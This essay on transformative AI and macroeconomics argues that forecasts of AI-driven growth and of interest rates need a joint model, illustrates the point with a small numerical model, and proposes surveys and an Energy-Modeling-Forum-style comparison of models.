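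By 1 December, market prices fully reflected a quarter-point rise by the Fed on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). On 4 December, the government reported that US employment had fallen by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected an increase of 92,000. The unemployment rate nevertheless fell to 4.0%, and analysts still expected the Fed to raise rates, according to *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย* (2026), from the Thai news service RYT9. One month's figures can't show whether AI contributed to the fall in employment, but Cook's problem would begin with data like these, in which hiring stops while the economy still shows few signs of slack.

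### AI as a shock from outside

Central bankers discuss how AI affects interest rates through investment, wealth, productivity and the distribution of income, an effect that technology forecasters leave out. They say much less about how interest rates affect AI. Most of their analysis treats AI as a shock to investment or productivity and assumes that the central bank's response does not change the technology's development.

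Musalem also considers how interest rates might affect AI. Some people argue for lower rates on the grounds that they would encourage investment in AI, which would raise productivity and eventually bring inflation down. He accepts that spending on research and new technology depends on the cost of finance, and cites several studies in which monetary policy influences productivity. But he thinks the argument relies too much on faith that AI will raise productivity and that the Fed's rate has a meaningful effect on AI investment. If investors began to doubt the Fed's commitment to low inflation, a cut could even raise long-term rates and discourage investment.

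He is probably right about small changes. In the earlier illustration of the user cost of capital, a quarter-point rise would increase the yearly cost of chips by less than 1% and that of a power plant by about 4%. A company that expects to double its computing power wouldn't change its plans for that. The effect through investors' confidence could be much larger. There was a hint of this in October, when Warsh reported that credit had tightened for some businesses since the September rise and that investors had become choosier. Business investment probably grew at a double-digit annual pace in the third quarter, but most of that quarter came before the rise, so the figure doesn't show how companies responded.

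Musalem also mentions a model by Ricardo Caballero with a fuller feedback, in which very high share prices shift income and funding in ways that help sustain the investment behind those prices. Because AI capital can do the work of people, over some range its return hardly falls as companies build more of it. With the same technology, the economy can then settle into a boom or not, depending on whether investors believe in it. Finance therefore helps determine how much AI the economy builds, which few models in the central-bank debate allow for.

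Central banks' work is also limited in the size of the shock it considers. The Minneapolis Fed describes economists who explore growth above 70% a year, or an economy without employment, as "dabbling in the fantastical future", and notes that most prefer to study current conditions. Central banks have a narrower focus partly because their job is to control inflation over the next two or three years, and they can change rates at the next meeting if the economy doesn't develop as expected.

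The best-known exception is a chart published by the Dallas Fed in June 2025, which extends the history of US output per person to 2050 along several paths. On one, AI keeps living standards growing at their usual rate, and on another it adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. On the two extreme paths, output per person soars after a singularity or falls to zero because of extinction. The bank's economists saw little evidence for either extreme and considered the 0.3-point path more reasonable. By 2050, the extra growth on that path would make the average American only a few thousand dollars a year better off.

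The extreme paths are illustrations, and the chart doesn't show interest rates. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, an extra 0.3 points of growth would raise the real rate by 0.3 points for ten years. On the singularity path, the real rate would rise without limit as growth did. No central bank appears to have modelled such a path with inflation, saving, investment in computing and its own policy rate all responding.

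Central banks' duty to concentrate on the next few years is now a weaker excuse for setting aside transformative AI, because some AI forecasts fall within that period. In September 2026, the median Fed policymaker expected the US economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027, and expected inflation to return to 2% only in 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The economic and AI forecasts could both be right, because replacing researchers at a few companies might not change GDP for some time. But a central bank that gave the AI forecast even a 10% chance would have a reason to work out what it would do in 2028.

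## What a joint model would have to solve

A central bank planning for 2028 would have to forecast AI progress, growth, investment and interest rates together, because each depends on the others. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty.

Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year. Investing x% of GDP in AI adds x percentage points to growth. Savers follow the Ramsey rule with impatience at 1% and σ at 1, so the real interest rate is 1% plus the growth rate. AI equipment loses 10% of its value each year. Companies would invest 8% of GDP in AI at a real rate of 3%, and they invest proportionately less as the user cost (interest plus depreciation) rises:

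growth = 2 + x

real rate = 1 + growth = 3 + x

x = 8 × 13 / (real rate + 10)

A technology forecaster who holds the rate at 3% gets investment of 8% of GDP and growth of 10%. An economist who takes that 10% as given gets a real rate of 11%. At 11%, though, the user cost is 21% instead of 13%, and companies would invest only 5.0% of GDP. Growth would then be 7.0% and the rate 8.0%, at which companies would invest a little more again. The two could keep exchanging numbers like this, or they could solve the equations together:

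x = 8 × 13 / (13 + x)

This gives investment of about 5.6% of GDP, growth of 7.6% and a real interest rate of 8.6%. Accounting for finance therefore lowers growth by 2.4 percentage points relative to the technology forecast.

So far, the boom has made equipment more expensive to hold but no more profitable. If AI also earns more per dollar invested, because it can do more or because its customers are richer, companies will accept a higher user cost. Investment stays at 8% of GDP, and the slowdown disappears, if returns rise in proportion to the user cost, which goes from 13 to 21, an increase of about 62%. If returns double, investment reaches 9.3% of GDP and growth reaches 11.3%, so the forecast that ignored interest rates was too low. Theory alone can't determine whether the correction to that forecast is negative or positive.

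| Version of the model | AI investment | Growth | Real rate | Rise in returns that cancels the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.6% of GDP | 7.6% | 8.6% | 62% |
| Equipment loses 30% of its value a year | 6.7% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
| σ is 0.5 | 6.4% | 8.4% | 6.2% | 31% |
| σ is 2 | 4.7% | 6.7% | 12.3% | 123% |
| Companies respond twice as strongly to user cost | 4.4% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 62% |

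(In the rows that change σ, impatience also changes, so that growth of 2% still goes with a rate of 3%.)

In the last row, how strongly companies respond to the user cost affects the correction's size but not its sign, which depends only on whether returns rise by more than the user cost.

The model's most generous assumption is that each 1% of GDP invested in AI adds one percentage point to growth. The five largest investors spent the equivalent of about 1.7% of US GDP in 2025, and Furman puts the effect of data centres on GDP so far at only 0.3%. If AI investment were half as productive as assumed, the forecaster would predict growth of 6% and the joint solution would be 5.2%. Including finance would then lower the forecast by 0.8 points instead of 2.4, so the error from leaving it out is largest in forecasts of the largest booms.

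### The evidence each link needs

A joint model most needs separate estimates of how AI investment responds to interest rates and to expected returns. In the small model, investment of 8% of GDP could mean ordinary returns and a 3% interest rate, or returns 62% higher and an 11% rate. A paper by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter examines what current AI investment implies about future productivity and growth. Working backwards from investment in this way requires an assumption about the return investors demand.

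To separate the two, researchers need changes in interest rates that have nothing to do with AI, such as surprises in central bank announcements. They could then compare the plans of data-centre builders that borrow with those of builders that pay from profits. Company accounts, bond sales and building permits would supply the data. Five companies do most of the spending, too few for reliable statistics, so the study would also have to follow individual projects and smaller builders.

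The next link runs from what AI can do to how much work it takes over. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, break it into pieces. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, people use it in 40% of the cases where they could, and each use cuts the cost by about 36% (0.45 in logarithms). With labour's share of income at 60%,

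gain in TFP = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

This is close to Acemoglu's method, but the inputs change from year to year. The researchers choose the 30% rather than deriving it from tests of AI systems. To measure it, someone could give AI systems released in different years the same random sample of real work, have employers grade the results, and plot the share of acceptable work against the computing power used in training. The resulting curve would replace the weakest formula in *GATE*, the first serious attempt at a joint model. A 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal suggests using software to compile a better list of tasks to sample from, based on hundreds of millions of job advertisements and CVs.

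Beliefs matter because the Ramsey rule depends on the growth people expect. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight mental tasks, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. With the median answers as inputs, the model's GDP is about 8% higher in 2030 than without AI. The questions didn't cover saving, but a follow-up survey could show a random half of respondents a forecast of early transformative AI, then ask everyone how much they plan to save and borrow. The forecast would make people save less if Chow and colleagues are right, and more if Maresca's model of competition for AI wealth is right. Bank records could then show whether respondents follow their plans.

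Who receives the gains depends partly on how much people save. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price. In the middle scenario, this leaves the average wage 1.9% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. If savers supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the wage would be 5.5% higher. If they supplied only about 1.5% more capital for each 1% rise in its rental price, the paper's formulas imply that AI would not raise the average wage at all. The model has no saving decisions, so it doesn't explain why the supply of capital would rise by 3%. It also doesn't distinguish computing from other capital, or allow for people saving less because they expect to be much richer in 2030.

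Ownership affects interest rates too, because people who expect to gain from AI may not be the ones who buy safe bonds. Surveys of household wealth could show how far the two groups overlap if they include stakes in private AI companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models how proposals for sharing the gains would change incomes and inequality, first when AI is only a tool, then when it fully automates some essential tasks, and finally when it automates all of them. A joint model would also include how each proposal affects saving.

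Governments could change the supply of savings as much as households do. Among the economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 72% supported retraining workers affected by AI and 37% supported a universal basic income, while the public was keener on such broad programmes. The choice of programme matters for interest rates because of its cost. Paying $10,000 a year to each of roughly 260 million American adults would take $2.6 trillion, or almost 9% of GDP. If the government borrowed that money, it would compete for savings with an AI boom of about the same size. Researchers could use budget models to estimate how much of the cost taxes would cover as wages become a smaller part of the tax base.

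Lending by foreign savers could reduce the rise in the real rate. If it halved the rise, the small model would give the same result as the row with σ at 0.5. Data on who buys American bonds, combined with a model of several countries, could show how much foreign savers are likely to lend. But if every large economy boomed at once, they couldn't draw on savings from elsewhere.

Adoption is the easiest link to observe and perhaps the most disputed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts writers on AI and jobs into three groups: the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade; the patient, who expect changes over several decades; and the excited, who expect AI to create more work than it removes. One of the two main disputes it finds among them is over the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption. Studies that follow the same firms for years, some in industries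 with strict licensing rules and some in industries with loose ones, would help measure those barriers. For a joint model, the studies should also record what firms pay for AI, because those payments finance the next round of computing.

### How far existing agendas go

Brynjolfsson and colleagues set out the most prominent research agenda for transformative AI, which has nine "Grand Challenges". Three concern how fast the economy grows, how it innovates and who receives the income. The other six concern who holds power within and between countries, the quality of information, the safety of AI, what would make life worthwhile and how to manage the transition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, according to a summary by the blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If TFP normally grows by 1% a year,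 the threshold is 3 to 5%, far lower than Chow and colleagues' 30% growth in output.

Anton Shenk, a researcher at the think tank RAND, takes a narrower approach in the AI Frontiers essay discussed in the first section. He looks for data that would settle the disputes over hard tasks, institutions and automated innovation.

| Link in a joint model | Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal | Shenk |
|---|---|---|
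| Investment and interest rates | an indicator to watch, in the 2024 draft | no test |
| From capabilities to tasks | studies of individual tasks | wages in easy and hard occupations |
| Beliefs about AI | market prices as a sign of expectations | no test |
| Ownership of the gains | income distribution, concentration of power | no test |
| Governments and foreign savers | taxes, social insurance and trade | no test |
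| Adoption | diffusion and the costs of adjustment | use of AI in regulated industries |

The agenda covers ownership and adoption well. The 2024 draft also lists long-term interest rates among the things economists should track, because they may reflect expected productivity growth, but it doesn't include the question of whether higher rates would slow AI down. Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the later version includes no questions about interest rates or saving. This omission is a poor reason to dismiss the agenda, which was meant to cover a wide range of topics, from warfare to the meaning of life without work. But a researcher could answer every question in it and still not know whether funding for the AI boom would run out.

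*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists macroeconomic policy as one of eight challenges. Under economic growth, the draft already includes the question of whether energy, computing or raw materials will hold growth back. The simplest fix would be to add savings to that question.

Shenk's tests are useful because they could show one side to be wrong. If institutions are the main obstacle, adoption should level off in industries such as health care, where licensing and liability rules are strict. If AI is automating innovation, patents per research dollar should rise, drug trials should succeed more often, and research output should start to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. In May 2026 he thought the evidence favoured the sceptics. Fewer than 10% of firms in most industries were using AI, and patents per researcher had not started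 to rise.

The innovation tests are slow. A drug trial takes years, so a rise in success rates would confirm a boom long after companies had decided how much to invest in it. Patent data would also miss the famous mathematics problems that AI has solved since 2025. A bigger gap is that none of Shenk's tests checks his optimistic case's assumption that capital markets will fund whatever earns a return. A fourth test could track AI investment through a period of rising real interest rates. If companies that depend on lenders cut their plans much more than companies with large profits, finance is holding AI back. If both keep investing as planned, expected returns are probably rising faster than the cost of capital.

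He also describes a danger that a joint model could examine. A government that borrows against an AI windfall may face a debt crisis if the windfall never arrives. Even before a crisis, its borrowing would raise interest rates for the companies expected to produce the windfall.

### Joint forecasts

Forecasts could start to fill the gap before anyone finishes a model. The design of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in which people forecast the economy under fixed AI scenarios, needs only a few more questions. The same respondents would predict, for each scenario:

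- growth in US GDP
- AI investment as a share of GDP
- the share of income that households save
- the yield on 10-year inflation-linked government bonds.

Someone who predicted growth of 10% and a real yield of 3% would then have to explain the combination. Foreign lending could plausibly explain it, as could gains that go to people who don't buy bonds. The survey should show respondents what their answers imply and let them revise, without forcing them to obey the Ramsey rule. This would reveal whether they had a reason for the combination or had never compared the two numbers.

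Those questions cover the effect of AI on finance. To measure the reverse effect, researchers would have to ask how a change in interest rates alters the chance of each scenario. A sensible respondent who is told only that the real yield will reach 5% in 2028 might raise the probability of rapid progress, because high rates could mean that investors expect a boom. The question has to give a cause unrelated to AI, such as a large increase in military borrowing, so that the answers measure how much AI would slow if capital became more expensive.

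Researchers could begin scoring these forecasts within months, because bond yields are available daily and investment figures quarterly, whereas a forecast of growth in 2050 takes decades to check. Respondents would probably stay close to today's yields, and few people can predict bond markets, so the differences between their answers for the slow and rapid scenarios would be more informative than the answers themselves. Length is another problem, because the original survey took eight hours and very few of the invited experts finished it. A short version for a panel that already meets every month would have a better chance of being completed.

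### The Energy Modeling Forum

Energy researchers have dealt with a similar division since the 1970s. *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* (Huntington, 2021) describes "bottom-up" models, which cover fuels and power stations in detail but often have little connection to the rest of the economy. It contrasts them with "top-down" models, which cover the whole economy and simplify the engineering. By 1979, researchers had built a hybrid, ETA-Macro, which joined a detailed account of energy technologies to a simple model of the US economy. GATE combines AI and the economy in much the same way.

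Most teams kept their own models, and Stanford University set up the Energy Modeling Forum in 1976 to compare them. In *Modeling for insights, not numbers*, Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982) recall a complaint of the time that a preoccupation with detailed numerical results had kept large computer models from influencing important decisions. In each of the forum's studies, a working group of officials and modellers agrees on a question and a set of scenarios. Each team runs the scenarios through its own model, and the group tries to explain why the answers differ.

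The first study, published in 1977, examined how much an energy shortage would reduce long-run economic output. The group drew a simple curve showing how the loss depended on how easily other inputs could replace energy, and compared each model's result with it. Differences in that ease of replacement explained much of a disagreement that had seemed complicated, although the effect of scarce energy on investment also mattered. A similar study of AI could examine how long a three-percentage-point rise in the real interest rate would delay the automation of half of all office work, and plot each model's answer against how strongly companies in that model respond to the cost of capital.

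The studies had practical effects. Some government analysts changed their assumptions about how energy demand responds to prices after talking to the other participants. In a later comparison, US officials learned that their estimate of the cost of cutting emissions was close to the average of ten models, so they hadn't chosen a conveniently low one. The Stanford Energy Modeling Forum's *A Communication Bridge Between Modelers and Decisionmakers* adds that the forum's studies settled questions such as the value of letting countries choose when, where and how to cut emissions. These accounts come from the forum and people who worked there, so teams' continued participation is better evidence of its usefulness. Browning and co-authors report a study of deep cuts in North American emissions in which teams ran the same scenarios on 16 models.

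Predicting energy markets went less well. Forecasters got oil prices wrong in the 1980s, partly because they expected demand to respond to falling prices as strongly as it had to rising ones. Forecasters could make a similar mistake with AI if they rely on data from the boom, which show how companies invest when optimism is growing and may not reliably predict what they do when lenders lose confidence.

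Comparisons can also go wrong when officials want a single number. A US government group ran three climate models on common scenarios to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by an extra tonne of emissions. The economist Robert Pindyck objected that such models rest on poorly supported damage figures, depend heavily on the discount rate and miss unlikely catastrophes. Some defenders replied that a rough estimate was a useful first step, others that the models were most useful for showing how the parts fit together. A joint AI model would face the same objections, with less data to answer them.

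An AI forum could begin with existing models. An economist could calculate how a rise in interest rates would change spending on computing, then feed the result into Whitfill and co-authors' model. Huntington recommends that nobody who owns one of the models run the comparison, which may be hard to arrange in such a small field. Korinek helped write at least three of the obvious candidates, so agreement among those three would be weaker evidence than it looked.

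The group could also test its models on the past. US long-term real rates rose sharply during 2022, yet the largest technology companies invested far more in AI afterwards. A model that predicts a slump in AI investment from 2023 either makes investors too sensitive to interest rates or leaves out the rise in expected returns after ChatGPT. But matching a few well-known years is weak evidence for a model that was tuned to match them, and teams competing on this test will be tempted to tune their models that way.

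### Why not to build one

The best argument against a joint model is that nobody knows the numbers to put in it. If it multiplies six uncertain quantities, one for each link, and each could plausibly be half or double the best guess, the result could be wrong by as much as a factor of 64. If the errors are independent, a typical error is still a factor of about 5.5 (2^√6). A forecast of "7.6% growth" from such a model would look much more reliable than an admission of ignorance but contain little more information. Officials under pressure might use it anyway, as they used the social cost of carbon.

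Feedback through the interest rate may narrow the range of growth forecasts. Suppose forecasters can't tell whether companies would invest 4%, 8% or 16% of GDP in AI at a 3% interest rate. With the rate fixed, the small model gives growth of 6%, 10% or 18%. With the rate free to move, it gives 5.2%, 7.6% or 11.3%. This roughly halves the range, because a bigger boom raises the cost of capital more. If returns rise faster than the user cost of capital, the feedback widens the range instead. The joint model may therefore be no more precise than the separate ones, but it shows which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most.

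Better data would do less to answer Kulveit's objection that advanced AI may break assumptions economists no longer notice. The Ramsey rule describes people who save to consume later. If AI systems came to own capital and reinvested everything they earned, human impatience would no longer determine the interest rate, and economists could not learn what did from household surveys.

One response is to stop the model before its assumptions fail. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors end their scenarios in 2030, largely because the scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, where GDP growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, people still control saving and spending. A government could use that scenario to check whether its unemployment insurance would survive.

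A model's bounds on growth can hold even if its forecasts are wrong. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, machines return 40% a year after wear, so the stock of machines can't grow faster than that even if its owners reinvest everything. At the saving rate the model's human households choose, growth is 18%. Different assumptions about who saves, and why, can therefore change growth only within the range below 40%. Growth could exceed 40% only if machines became more productive or cheaper to build, which depends on engineering.
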